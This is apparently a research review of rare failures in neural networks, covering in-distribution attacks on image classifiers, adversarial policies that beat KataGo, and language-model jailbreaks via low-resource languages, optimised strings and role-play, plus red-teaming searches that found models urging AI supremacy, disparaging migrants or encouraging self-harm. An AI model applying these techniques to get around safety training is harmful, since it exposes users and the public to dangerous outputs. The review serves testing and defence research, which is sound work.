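The sphere experiment had a known distribution but did not use images. Madan, Sasaki and colleagues (2025), in *In-Distribution Adversarial Attacks on Object Recognition Models Using Gradient-Free Search*, used computer graphics to generate images from a known distribution.

The researchers took three-dimensional models of objects in 11 categories and rendered each object about 1,000 times, producing roughly half a million training images. Ten numbers described the camera, including its position, where it pointed, which way was up and how wide its view was. Another 11 described each of up to four lights. The researchers chose these numbers at random from fixed ranges and gave every object the same plain material and background. They could therefore check whether a new image belonged to the training distribution by looking at its camera and lighting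 settings.

Their search, CMA-Search, is an evolutionary method that uses only the network's answers and probabilities, with no gradients. To attack through the camera, it works as follows:

1. Start with the camera settings of a correctly classified image.
2. Generate a batch of slightly different settings at random, and render an image for each.
3. If the network misclassifies any of these images, stop.
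4. Otherwise, keep the settings that made the network least confident in the right answer, and use them to decide where and in which directions to sample next.
5. Repeat from step 2, for up to 15 rounds.

The table shows how often this search succeeded for several networks. ResNet18 and the two networks designed to handle shifted images are convolutional networks, which detect local patterns across the image. ViT and DeiT are transformers, which process an image as a set of patches.

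| Network | Accuracy on familiar objects | Camera attacks that succeeded | Average change in camera settings | Lighting attacks that succeeded |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anti-aliased network | 82% | 45% | 2.3% | 40% |
| Truly shift-invariant network | 80% | 53% | 2.2% | 25% |
| ResNet18, pretrained | 76% | 58% | 1.8% | 36% |
| ResNet18 | 75% | 71% | 1.8% | 42% |
| DeiT, distilled | 64% | 86% | 1.2% | 55% |
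| DeiT | 63% | 85% | 1.3% | 51% |
| ViT | 58% | 85% | 1.3% | 65% |

Shifting the camera settings by around 2% of their range was typically enough to turn a correct answer into a wrong one. The resulting image had no artificial noise added and could still have appeared in the training data. This is strong evidence against the view that networks fail on altered images only because those images fall outside the training distribution.

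Madan and colleagues also plotted the camera settings of misclassified images and found the networks' errors spread across all viewpoints, with no clear pattern. People, by contrast, find it harder to recognise objects that are upside down or seen from odd angles. Searching the strangest viewpoints first probably wouldn't have helped a tester much.

That finding is limited because Madan and colleagues chose camera orientations evenly. Upside-down objects were as common in the training data as upright ones, so viewpoints that are strange to people were no less familiar to the networks. The experiment therefore tests whether extreme viewpoints are harder when training covers them equally, but not whether viewpoints that are rare in training cause more errors. The researchers also judged the pattern by eye, so they could have missed a modest difference.

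The errors were also common. The networks were only 58% to 82% accurate on objects they had seen in training. ResNet18 misclassified a quarter of new images, so if its errors were independent, five random images would have about a 76% chance of including at least one error. Errors inside the distribution are therefore unsurprising, and the new finding is how close they were to correctly classified images. The least accurate networks were also the easiest to attack through the camera, as expected if the search was mostly finding ordinary errors.

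Madan and colleagues tried a similar search on ImageNet photographs, using a model that estimates how a scene would look from a slightly different position. Small changes of viewpoint again caused errors in a ResNet18 and CLIP. The researchers call these results only approximately in-distribution because they could not be sure that the generated views resembled real photographs closely enough.

### Errors at the border of a class

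Madan and colleagues' better evidence on errors that are rare comes from a simpler task. Each input is a list of numbers, which all lie between −10 and 10 in one class and between 20 and 40 in the other. The two classes are so far apart that almost any method can separate them, and nearly all the attacked networks were over 99% accurate. Yet the search found an error inside the distribution from nearly every starting point, unless the training set was very large.

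In the slices of input space that Madan and colleagues drew, the errors formed a continuous region rather than isolated pockets. The region lay next to the boundary between the classes, just inside the range of valid inputs. The network had learned a boundary in slightly the wrong place, as when a programmer types `water > 10` instead of `water >= 10`.

Random tests can miss such an error. Suppose each input has 100 numbers and the network puts an input in the lower class only if their average is below 8, while a correct cutoff could be anywhere between 10 and 20. A random input from the lower class has an average near 0, with a standard deviation of about 0.58, so the network's cutoff is nearly 14 standard deviations away. Random testing would almost certainly not find a mistake, but the network misclassifies a valid lower-class input in which every number is 9.

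Whether that input is at the edge depends on the definition. All valid inputs in the class have the same probability density, so it is not at the edge by that measure. Each of its 100 numbers is in the top 5% of its range. One value that high is normal, since about five of 100 random numbers will be, but it is unusual for all 100 to be that high together. The input is also at least as far from a typical input as two random inputs are from each other, so an error can be inside the distribution without being close to most of it.

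More training data eventually fixed the problem, but the amount required grew quickly with the number of dimensions. Going from 20 to 100 dimensions increased the required amount almost a hundredfold, and 10 million examples were not enough for 500 dimensions. Adding 20,000 of the errors to a training set of 100,000 made no difference with 100 dimensions.

A network's random starting weights also affected its vulnerability. When Madan and colleagues took one network that resisted the attack and retrained it on the same data from different starting weights, the attack's success rate rose to 99%. When they instead changed the training data or its order, the rate stayed at 22% or below. Two networks with the same training data and nearly the same test accuracy can therefore differ greatly in how often an attack finds errors.

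### Legal Go positions that self-play seldom produces

Go programs are a useful comparison because the rules define exactly which inputs are valid. KataGo, one of the strongest programs, learned mainly by playing against itself and plays far better than any human. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained a second program solely to beat KataGo. The second program won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, even though human amateurs could easily beat it.

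Its most effective method was to get KataGo to form a large ring of stones, then slowly surround it. KataGo did not seem to detect the danger until it was too late to save the stones. Human experts learned the method and beat KataGo without computer help.

Every move in these games is legal, and most look harmless individually. But strong players have little reason to build such rings, so self-play games probably contain very few of them. The positions are therefore at the edge of KataGo's training distribution, by the combination definition. A tester who tried inputs that are extreme in a simple sense, such as a nearly full board, would not have found them.

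KataGo's failure rate on these positions is very high, but their share of its losses depends on the opponent. They hardly ever occur in normal play, but an opponent who knows the trick can create them in every game, as with the doctored bank card.

The weakness was also hard to remove. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested three defences, including repeated rounds of training against new attackers. Some stopped known attacks, but newly trained attackers beat all three, mostly with other versions of the same ring. The defences had fixed many individual positions without removing the failure region.

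### Defences in 2025 and 2026

The main defence for image classifiers is adversarial training, in which developers attack the network during training and teach it the right answers for the altered images. In the comparison by Salvatore and colleagues, an ordinary CIFAR-10 network was about 95% accurate on clean images but 0% accurate when an attacker could change each pixel value by up to 8 levels out of 255. One of the most robust networks reached 71% under the same attack.

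That is substantial progress, but an attacker can still make the network misclassify 29% of test images with changes that people barely notice. The 71% is also an upper bound, because a stronger attack might succeed where the known ones failed. Even the most robust networks confidently recognised categories in a far wider range of images than people would. Salvatore and colleagues did find a few categories, such as dogs and horses, for which images generated from noise started to look like real examples.

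Other defences clean up an image before it reaches the network, for example by compressing it or removing noise. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues tested both methods alongside adversarial training. Attackers generally had to make larger changes to get past the defences, but attacks still tended to get easier as resolution increased. For the CLIP-based classifier with adversarial training, the mean squared change needed at the highest resolution was less than a fifth of that at the lowest.

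Benchmarks may also overstate how well defences work. Amerehi and Healy (2025), in *Robust Image Classifiers Fail under Shifted Adversarial Perturbations*, point out that evaluations often test one type of alteration at a time, while real attackers can modify their methods or combine several. A network trained to resist small changes to individual pixels may still misclassify an image when the camera turns slightly.

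## Jailbreaks and unfamiliar inputs to language models

The best evidence that rare failures sit at the edges of the input distribution comes from language models. In pretraining, the first stage of their training, they learn to predict the next word of text drawn largely from the internet, so the probability of a text under that pretraining distribution is a natural measure of how familiar it is. Models make more mistakes on improbable text, but the error rate is often only two to seven times as high. That difference is too small to put most failures at the edges unless unfamiliar inputs are common in use.

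Jailbreaks are prompts that get a model to comply with requests its developers trained it to refuse. They are harder to place at the edge of the input distribution or inside it, because a prompt can be familiar from pretraining yet unlike anything in the later training that teaches a model to refuse.

### Improbable answers and rare tasks

*Embers of Autoregression* (2023) predicted, from the way language models learn, that they would do worse on rare tasks than on equally complex common ones, and worse when the right answer was an improbable piece of text. It also predicted that improbable inputs would cause errors, but fewer than improbable answers would. In one test of the prediction about improbable answers, recounted in *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025), GPT-4 decoded messages in a simple cipher and got 51% right when the answer was a probable sentence, but 13% when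 it was an improbable string of words.

A tester who looks for strange prompts could easily miss this weakness, because an ordinary question can have an improbable answer.

Reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before they answer, have reduced these effects. *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024) tested OpenAI's o1. The model formed acronyms from the first letters of words 100% of the time and from the second letters, a much rarer task, 99.9% of the time. But on a harder sorting test, in which every word began with "i", o1 was more reliable at alphabetical order than at reverse order. Easier tests had hidden this difference because o1 got nearly everything right. Its accuracy on ciphers still ranged from 92% for the most probable answers to 47% for the least probable.

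Newer models show the same pattern. *The Table Says Otherwise* (2026) tested models on questions about tables of data, then changed the tables to contradict what the models had learned in pretraining, while keeping the wording of the questions the same. On the hardest questions, GPT-5.4-Mini's accuracy fell from 77% to 58% and Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite's from 95% to 89%. Rare words can also lower accuracy, though less consistently. *FreqBLiMP* (2026) tested six models on whether sentences were grammatical. Swapping common words for very rare ones cut their accuracy on one passive construction from 91% to 76%, but accuracy on some other constructions held up.

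The largest gap comes from programming. *EsoLang-Bench* (Sharma and Chopra, 2026) gave models 80 problems that the best models could all solve in Python or JavaScript. In five obscure programming languages, no model solved more than about 11% of them. One of these languages, Brainfuck, has only eight commands. GitHub has about 340 times as many projects labelled Python as Brainfuck.

Unfamiliarity explains only part of this, because these languages are also hard to use by design. In a follow-up study, *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages* (Sharma, Thorat and Chopra, 2026), models could run and revise their code. The table shows GPT-5.4's results in both studies.

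| How GPT-5.4 worked on the Brainfuck problems | Solved, out of 80 |
| --- | --- |
| One attempt, with the language's documentation | 2 |
| Up to five attempts, with error messages | 5 |
| Free use of tools, but writing Brainfuck directly | 29 |
| Free use of tools, with no restriction | 79 |

In the last case, the model often wrote Python programs that produced the Brainfuck code, which turned an unfamiliar task into a familiar one. Weaker models rarely managed this, and one solved only 4 of the 80 problems with the same tools. So a tester needs to know what tools a model will have to predict how it will do on unfamiliar inputs.

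### Rare facts and low-resource languages

A model may get an obscure fact wrong because it never learned the fact or because it can't retrieve it. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) separated these causes using 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. It counted a fact as stored if the model could supply it when given the passage leading up to it, and as recalled if the model could also answer differently worded questions without the passage.

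Google's Gemini 3 Pro had stored 99.5% of the facts from the most-viewed fifth of pages and 94.5% from the least-viewed fifth. Without reasoning first, it recalled 84.6% of the popular facts it had stored but only 63.3% of the rare ones. With reasoning, the figures rose to about 96% and 83%.

Reasoning therefore narrowed the gap in failure rates between rare and popular facts from 21 percentage points to 12.5. But it removed a larger proportion of the failures on popular facts, so failure went from 2.4 times as likely on rare facts as on popular ones to about 4 times as likely. Failures on rare facts, at the edge of the distribution, became less common but made up a larger share of those that remained.

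A language model can be almost as accurate about unfamiliar subjects as about familiar ones, even when it recalls fewer facts about them. *Beyond Questions* (2026) measured how much models know about people, places and other entities. GPT-5.4 recalled 24% of the facts about obscure entities and 39% of those about popular ones, but 76% of its statements about obscure entities were correct, compared with 79% for popular ones.

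Low-resource languages are those with little text available for training. Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený (2026), in *M-GATE*, had models translate English into 29 languages and back. Translation quality had a correlation of 0.86 with the logarithm of each language's share of a large collection of web pages. Across successive model releases, the gap between high-resource and low-resource languages shrank by about a third, as the average score rose from 0.82 to 0.85 for high-resource languages and from 0.33 to 0.51 for low-resource ones. On another translation test, in *Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss* (2026), the best model still scored 93.0 on high-resource languages and 79.4 on low-resource ones.

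Monjur, Nisar and colleagues (2026), in *LoWAgent*, built six websites in five languages and asked models to do the same tasks in each language, such as booking a train. GPT-6 Luna completed 83.6% of the tasks in English, 74.7% in Hindi and 68.0% in Urdu. In three of the four languages other than English, its completion rate fell further below its English rate than the earlier GPT-5.6 Luna's did, so a newer model doesn't always have a smaller gap between languages.

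These languages are at the edge of the pretraining distribution but not necessarily of the deployment distribution. Tagalog has roughly 80 million speakers, but Burkert and colleagues class it as low-resource because most of the Philippine internet is in English.

If unfamiliar inputs fail r times as often as familiar ones, they cause most failures only when they make up more than 1/(1 + r) of the inputs a model receives, by the arithmetic at the start of the report.

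| Model and comparison | Failure rate, familiar | Failure rate, unfamiliar | Ratio | Share of use needed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| o1, ciphers with probable or improbable answers | 8% | 53% | 6.6 | 13% |
| Gemini 3 Pro with reasoning, popular or rare stored facts | 4.1% | 16.6% | 4.0 | 20% |
| GPT-6 Luna, web tasks in English or Urdu | 16.4% | 32.0% | 2.0 | 34% |
| GPT-5.4-Mini, tables that fit or contradict its training | 23% | 42% | 1.8 | 35% |

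All four rows support step 2 of the edge argument, that failure becomes more likely towards the edge. Whether they also support step 3, that most failures occur there, depends on who uses the model. A service for Urdu speakers would easily pass the 34% mark, while a general chatbot probably would not.

### Familiar from pretraining, unfamiliar to safety training

After pretraining, developers train a model to refuse harmful requests. *Jailbroken* (2023) proposed two reasons why this safety training fails. One is competing objectives. Developers also train models to follow instructions, and an attacker can exploit the conflict between the two goals without using unfamiliar inputs.

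The other reason is mismatched generalisation. Pretraining covers many kinds of input that safety training doesn't, so a model may understand a request without having learned to refuse it in that form. Such a request is in the interior of the pretraining distribution but at the edge of the safety-training distribution. Language is the clearest example. According to *Assessing the Impact of Language Disparity on Multilingual Linguistic Ability* (2026), training after pretraining mostly uses high-resource languages because suitable data in other languages are scarce.

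On this account, the strangest inputs are not the most dangerous. A model that barely knows a language may fail to refuse a harmful request in it, but it can't give much help either. The following invented numbers illustrate the effect.

| How well the model knows the language | Requests it does not refuse | Unrefused replies that are usable | Requests that get usable harmful help |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
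| Very well | 1% | 95% | about 1% |
| Fairly well | 60% | 70% | 42% |
| Barely | 95% | 2% | about 2% |

Something like the bottom row may explain a result from Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*. They tested eight kinds of attack on three open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Attacks in low-resource languages succeeded 96.0% of the time when the researchers judged replies by keyword matching, which typically means looking for stock refusal phrases, but 2.7% of the time when they used a stricter evaluator. Most of the replies were apparently neither refusals nor harmful.

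*Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) describes a 2023 study in which translating unsafe English prompts into low-resource languages raised the rate at which they got past one model's safeguards from under 1% to 79%. The gap between languages has since shrunk a great deal. *ROK-FORTRESS* (2026) repeated another early test, MultiJail, with 13 newer models and ten languages. The models gave unsafe replies to 24.5% of prompts in low-resource languages and 22.2% in high-resource ones.

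Individual models differed from the average. Claude Opus 4.5 was 0.3 points safer in low-resource languages, but Mistral Large 3 was 8.8 points less safe and Llama 3.1-8B, a much smaller model, was 17.4 points less safe. *ROK-FORTRESS* also reports that every leading model from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google was within one point of zero, but its own figure for Gemini 3 Pro is 2.8.

The gap may have narrowed because developers have had several years to add these languages to safety training, not because safety training now generalises to unfamiliar inputs. Adding the languages would move them from the edge of the safety-training distribution into its interior. Models could still be as vulnerable to inputs that nobody has thought to add as they once were to these languages. *Improving Large Language Model Safety with Contrastive Representation Learning* (2025) measured how far several defences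 carry over to unfamiliar formats, by comparing how much they change the model's internal representations of harmful requests. The defences scored between 0.6 and 0.8, where 1 means that a defence carries over fully.

Researchers have also looked inside models to see what goes wrong. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026) found that models can distinguish harmful from harmless requests in lower-resource languages but still fail to refuse the harmful ones. In *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (2026), prompts in these languages were only weakly connected to the internal patterns associated with safety in English. Both results fit the mismatch account, because they suggest the model understands the request but hasn't learned to connect it to a refusal.

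*Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* (2025) argues that jailbreaks exploit a deeper flaw in how models represent inputs, not only gaps in what safety training covered. Across 20 open-weight models, a jailbreak that worked on one was more likely to work on another if the two represented inputs similarly. But models with similar representations may also have similar gaps, so the correlation doesn't rule out gaps as the full explanation.

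### How improbable jailbreaks are

Some automated attacks produce strings that read as gibberish. *Breaking the Assumptions* (Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy, 2026) cites a measurement that nearly 90% of the strings from one well-known method have a perplexity above 1,000. A perplexity of 1,000 means that each successive piece of text is, on average, about as hard for the model to predict as a random choice among 1,000 options. These strings are at the edge of the pretraining distribution by the density definition, and they practically never occur in ordinary use.

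Jailbreaks may not need to sit at the edges of the input distribution, however. In *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks*, Boreiko, Panfilov and colleagues (2024) counted how often pairs of neighbouring tokens (words or parts of words) occur in a large body of real text. They used the counts to build a filter that lets through 99.9% of natural text.

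Without the filter, the strongest attack succeeded 89% of the time on average across ten open-weight models. The filter blocked nearly all of the strings it produced, but when Boreiko and colleagues restricted the search to text that would pass the filter, the attack still succeeded 82% of the time. The success rate fell from 82% to 63% for Llama2-7b, but only from 97% to 96% for the newer Llama3.1-8b. The unrestricted search had found very improbable strings, even though many less improbable strings also caused failures.

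A string can pass this filter and still make no sense, because the filter checks only short runs of neighbouring tokens. Methods designed to produce more readable text did much worse, with average success rates between 10% and 22%. This gives step 2 some support, but the methods also differ in ways other than how natural their text is.

Other jailbreaks read like normal writing. Pratap and colleagues collected 100 of them, some with unusual framings such as role-play, from more than 40 public sources and tried them on six open-weight models. A perplexity filter flagged none of the prompts in 3,000 tests, 346 of which were successful jailbreaks. These failures are inside the pretraining distribution, as measured by text probability.

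The strangest framings do not seem to work best. *Guarding the Guardrails* (2025) sorted the conversations from a red-teaming challenge into seven families of technique. Encoding and obfuscation, which disguise the text of a request, had the lowest success rate, 9.4%. Some participants succeeded simply by asking. Nguyen and colleagues found that plain requests can also succeed by chance when someone repeats them often enough.

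### Where jailbreaks lie inside the model

Text probability ignores meaning, so researchers also compare the numerical representations a model computes as it processes a prompt. The optimised strings are at the edge by this measure too. *Revisiting JBShield* (2026) found them in a region that few harmless or plainly harmful prompts occupy.

It is less clear whether readable jailbreaks are at the edge of the input distribution or inside it. *Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace* (2026) separated prompts that use role-play and similar framings from harmless ones in the model's early layers. But *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (2026) reports that jailbreak prompts start near openly malicious ones and move towards harmless ones in deeper layers. *Measuring the Wrong Thing* (2026) similarly notes that effective jailbreaks can shift a harmful prompt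 towards the harmless region. If so, these attacks work because the model comes to treat the request as ordinary, and a detector that looks for unusual representations would be least likely to catch the most effective ones.

A classifier trained on labelled examples can separate two groups of prompts even if both lie in crowded parts of the space, so the finding about early layers doesn't show that role-play prompts are far from normal ones. The classifier behind that finding was also trained and tested on jailbreaks from the same original collection, so it may partly have learned the collection's style.

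### Known jailbreaks lie where people looked

The number of known jailbreaks of a given type depends on how often people try that type and how often it works. In the challenge described in *Guarding the Guardrails*, 51% of the conversations used impersonation or fiction. Success rates for the seven families of jailbreaks ranged only from 9.4% to 17.2%, so a count of successful jailbreaks would mostly reflect what participants chose to try.

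Suppose testers make 900 jailbreak attempts with role-play, which works 10% of the time, and 100 with plain rewordings, which work 20% of the time. They will record about 90 successes from role-play and 20 from rewordings. Role-play will then account for about 82% of the recorded jailbreaks, even though rewordings are twice as likely to work.

Suppose the developers then fix most of the role-play failures and the testers switch to rewordings. The next 900 attempts produce about 180 successes. The success rate of rewordings has been 20% all along, but the weakness looks new. Something similar may have happened with real jailbreaks. Pratap and colleagues point out that developers designed most current defences against optimised strings, and fluent jailbreaks have none of the properties those defences detect.

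The search method also affects which failures are recorded. According to Boreiko and colleagues, manual red teaming missed many attacks that were unnatural but very successful. People tend to write readable prompts, so their records overrepresent failures on ordinary-looking inputs. Unnatural inputs are overrepresented in the records of automated methods that are not designed to produce readable text.

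*ROK-FORTRESS* shows how the choice of prompts can even reverse a result. It used jailbreak prompts that were written for the study, refined repeatedly on American models, and then translated into Korean. Across 14 models, the Korean versions drew less harmful replies, with risk scores about 10 percentage points lower on average. This seems to contradict the evidence that models are less safe in less common languages.

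But when the researchers reduced the prompts to short, direct requests, the average difference shrank to about 0.9 points, and open-source models complied more often in Korean than in English. The refined prompts had probably become specialised to English, so translation weakened them. Closed models still complied less often in Korean, which the choice of prompts doesn't explain.

The method used to judge failures adds another bias. Low-resource languages would look like a severe weakness of the models that Nguyen and colleagues tested in a record based on keyword matching, but would hardly appear in one based on the team's stricter evaluator.

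### Sampling that would correct for this

To compare jailbreak rates at the edge and in the interior, researchers would need to control where they look. A suitable study would have four parts:

1. Choose a set of harmful requests before testing, and express each one in every form under comparison, such as different languages, framings and levels of text probability.
2. Within each form, pick prompts at random from a list drawn up without knowing which ones work.
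3. Spend the same effort on each form, judge every reply in the same way, and report the failed attempts as well as the successful ones.
4. Weight each form's success rate by how often it occurs in use.

In the example with role-play and rewordings, about 200 attempts at each would usually be enough to tell a 10% success rate from a 20% one. Equal effort matters because changing only the number and arrangement of attempts can reverse the ranking of two attacks, as Nguyen and colleagues showed.

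The weights should come from a random sample of real conversations. If researchers sample only conversations a safety filter has flagged, they will miss the kinds of jailbreak the filter doesn't detect. Attacks and ordinary use also need separate weights, because attack frequencies soon go out of date.

Even this design would measure how well a typical prompt of each form works, but an attacker needs only the best one. It would also miss any form that nobody had listed. Random samples of real conversations can reveal some of these forms, but only after someone has started using them.

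## Language model failures on ordinary requests

Some failures happen on familiar subjects and without a jailbreak. In *Chunky Post-Training*, Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026) asked Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic, "Is 5+8=13?" It replied that this was wrong, then gave 5+8=13 as the right answer. The model rejected most of the small sums they tried in this form, but its answers depended on the wording. It rejected the sum in all 20 tries of "Is it correct that 2+5=7?" and in none of 20 tries of "Is it true that 2+5=7?" A tester looking for strange inputs would have no reason to try one of these questions before the other.

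Other failures occur only when several common features appear together, as with the microwave oven that fails at one combination of power and time. Suppose a model misbehaves only when a user asks in Chinese for a list about technology in the distant future. If each of these four features occurs independently in one request in 20, all four occur together in one request in 160,000. A random test set of 1,000 requests has about a 0.6% chance of containing such a request, but a service that handles ten million requests a day receives about 60 of them daily.

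Image classification researchers met this problem earlier and called it hidden subgroups. Suppose 95% of a test set's cow photographs show grass and 5% show sand, and a classifier gets 99% of the grass photographs right but only 60% of the sand ones. Its accuracy on cows is 97%, which hides the weakness on sand because the label "cow" does not record the background. In error-slice discovery, researchers group similar misclassified images and look for a description that fits each group, such as "cows on sand".

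In *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020) studied why classifiers rely on features such as backgrounds, which may correlate with the right label only in the training data. They found that classifiers can rely on such features even in tasks that should be easy to learn.

### Searching for categories of request

Rahn, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Abstractive Red-Teaming of Language Model Character*, look for similar groups among requests to language models. They argue that fixed test sets are too small to catch rare failures, while automated searches for a single bad prompt tend to find wording that no user will type. They instead search for categories, which are descriptions that fit many different requests, such as "The query is in Chinese. The query asks about family roles."

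Their method needs three trained models:

- The **category generator** writes categories that resemble real requests. To train it, Rahn and colleagues collected 1.4 million opening messages from public chat datasets and had Claude 3.7 Sonnet describe each one with ten attributes, covering its content, style and format.
- The **query generator** takes a category and writes realistic requests that fit it.
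- The **reward model** scores how badly an answer violates a principle, such as "The assistant should not be sexist." It learned from GPT-4.1-Mini's choices about which of two request-and-answer pairs was the worse violation.

A category's score is the average score of the tested model's answers to 16 generated requests that fit the category.

A search for high scores will often find users asking for bad behaviour, so Rahn and colleagues trained a fourth model, a filter, to rate how openly the user asks for a violation. If the user asks too openly, the request gets the lowest possible score, however bad the answer. A stricter threshold pushes the search towards innocent requests.

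One of the two search algorithms, category-level reinforcement learning (CRL), trains the category generator to propose categories like those that scored well more often. The query generator does not change, which keeps the requests natural and varied.

The other algorithm, query-category iteration (QCI), trains nothing during the search:

1. Generate requests from random categories, and keep the five that drew the worst answers.
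2. Have Claude 3.7 Sonnet describe what these requests have in common, using five attributes.
3. Write new requests from subsets of those attributes, and add some from new random categories.
4. Keep the five worst cases found so far, and return to step 2.

The subsets in step 3 help separate the attributes that cause the failure from those that happened to be present. If requests without an attribute get equally bad answers, that attribute will tend to drop out of the description.

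### What the category searches found

Rahn and colleagues used 12 principles from the constitution Anthropic published for Claude in 2023. They report failures from seven models, but compared the algorithms on only four. Each search could send up to 102,400 requests to the model under test. The baseline had the same limit and tested about 6,400 random categories with 16 requests each. The table gives the average score of the best category for GPT-4.1-Mini.

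| Principle | Random categories | CRL | QCI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No advocacy of AI supremacy | 1.5 | 10.9 | 10.1 |
| No abuse of the user | −1.1 | 7.8 | 3.3 |
| No religious discrimination | −1.7 | 2.6 | 2.8 |
| No support for illegal activity | −1.6 | 2.4 | 2.1 |

Both algorithms also beat the baseline on all 12 principles for Llama-3.1-8B. CRL usually ended with the higher score, but QCI found good categories with fewer requests.

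Only the differences between these scores are meaningful, because the reward model learned only to predict which of two cases GPT-4.1-Mini would call worse. A gap of four points means that GPT-4.1-Mini should call the higher-scoring case worse about 98% of the time. No score marks where a violation begins, so the table does not show how often the models broke a principle.

Rahn and colleagues also switched off the filter for this comparison. In one run on the abuse principle, CRL's best category for GPT-4.1-Mini was requests telling the model to be rude and aggressive, with strong profanity in Spanish. The table therefore shows that the algorithms search efficiently, but not how much they help find failures on ordinary requests. The evidence for ordinary requests is a set of examples found with the filter on.

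When asked in Chinese for a timeline of technology over the next hundreds or thousands of years, for example, Llama-3.1-8B often predicted that AI would come to rule humanity or wipe it out. Rahn and colleagues report that the model is far more likely to produce such content when a question about future technology is in Chinese and calls for a sequential list.

Rahn and colleagues measured the effect of each attribute more carefully in a second example. When asked in Russian for a specific number of disadvantages of Paris from the point of view of tourists, Claude 3.5 Haiku presented migrants as a problem in about 29% of its answers. The researchers then changed one attribute at a time, for instance replacing Russian with Ukrainian or Paris with Rome. All 20 changes they tried lowered the rate.

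This is good evidence that the combination matters. But the search picked that combination for its high score, so most changes would probably lower the rate. Some of the attributes may also cause a few failures by themselves, since a lower rate is not necessarily zero.

### Accidental lessons from post-training

Rahn and colleagues suspect that many of these failures come from what Murray and colleagues propose as a cause and call "chunky" post-training. After pretraining, developers train a model on many separate datasets, each meant to teach one behaviour, such as writing code, refusing harmful requests or correcting false claims. If the prompts in one dataset happen to share a feature, the model may learn to produce that dataset's behaviour whenever a prompt has that feature.

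The research institute Ai2 published all the training data for its language model Tülu 3. About 250 of the training examples ask when someone invented something they did not invent, such as when James Watt invented the aeroplane, and the answer corrects the mistake. Tülu 3 learned to correct questions that contained no mistake as well. When asked when Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod, it replied that he had not invented it.

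To test whether these examples were the cause, Murray and colleagues trained new models on different mixtures of data. Models rejected fewer true claims when they were trained on fewer of the corrections, or when the training data also included true claims with proper answers. All of the new models still rejected over 90% of the false claims, as the developers wanted.

Murray and colleagues traced other failures to features that most people would regard as mere style:

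| Feature of the prompt | Where it appears in the training data | Effect on Tülu 3 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Formal words such as "elucidate" | 85% of the uses of "elucidate" come from one coding dataset | writes code that nobody asked for |
| LaTeX, a notation for formulas | 23% of prompts in one maths dataset, but 0.07% in the others | uses a Python maths package 50% more often, and invents its output because it cannot run it |
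| Headings such as "Context:" | data-extraction tasks that ask for very short answers | writes answers 70% shorter, and scores 14% lower on reasoning questions |

The headings barely affected Qwen2-7B, a model with different training data, which suggests that the headings did not simply make the questions harder. But only experiments that change the training data can show the cause directly. Murray and colleagues ran one on a harmless behaviour: Tülu 3 ended its answers to two-part maths problems with "I hope it is correct". They deleted the phrase from the training answers, and models trained on the edited data never used it.

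Larger models seem to have the same problem. The 8-billion, 70-billion and 405-billion-parameter versions of Tülu 3 all learned the accidental associations that Murray and colleagues measured. Later reinforcement learning strengthened some associations and weakened others, but generally did not remove them.

The evidence is weaker for commercial models, because outsiders cannot inspect their training data. Haiku 4.5's rejection of sums looks like a case of chunky post-training, but Murray and colleagues found no clear pattern in which wordings trigger it. A link between chunky post-training and the Chinese timelines or the complaints about Paris is only suspected.

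If the explanation is right, these failures contradict step 2 of the edge argument, which holds that failure becomes more likely towards the edge. Tülu 3 gets the lightning rod question wrong because the question closely resembles training examples that called for a different answer. When Murray and colleagues put other exchanges before the question, the model rejected fewer true claims, even when those exchanges showed it rejecting claims. They think the extra text made the prompt less like the training examples, which were all short, single questions. If so, this failure became rarer as the input moved away from the training data.

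A tester could look for features that each training dataset has by accident, though this requires access to the data. The tester could then search for prompts that are typical of one dataset but call for the behaviour taught by another. Such prompts need not be unusual.

### Searches for single prompts

Other researchers search for individual prompts and try to keep them natural. In *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents*, Li, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) trained an "investigator" language model that takes a description of an unwanted behaviour and writes a prompt meant to produce it. The training rewards prompts that work, and also favours variety and fluent text.

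One set of targets came from a benchmark of popular misconceptions, such as the belief that the colour red angers bulls. For this belief, the investigator generated an indirect question about the visual and auditory cues matadors use to provoke the bull, and Llama-3.1-8B's output stated that the cape's movement and colour stimulate the bull to charge. With up to 25 prompts per target, the investigator elicited 85% of the misconceptions and 81% of a set of disturbed behaviours taken from a psychiatric manual.

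These rates are high partly because the investigator had many tries. If each prompt had an independent 7% chance of working, at least one of 25 would work about 85% of the time. Most of the success also came before reinforcement learning, since an investigator trained only to predict which prompt led to a given answer already reached 82% and 76%. Llama-3.1-8B may simply repeat misconceptions readily when someone raises the subject.

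Rarer behaviours are harder to search for because nearly every prompt fails to produce them, and the investigator can't tell which prompts came close. A fuzzer has the same problem with a four-byte equality check. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, introduced a partial solution in 2025. Schwettmann explains in *Scalable Oversight and Understanding* that a separate model proposes answers, which the lab uses to calculate a lower bound on the target's tendency to show the behaviour. This bound can rise before the behaviour appears, so it can guide the search.

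The models Transluce tested this way include versions of Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek, according to 3Blue1Brown's *3b1b Talent*. Transluce found ordinary-seeming prompts that led models to encourage self-harm.

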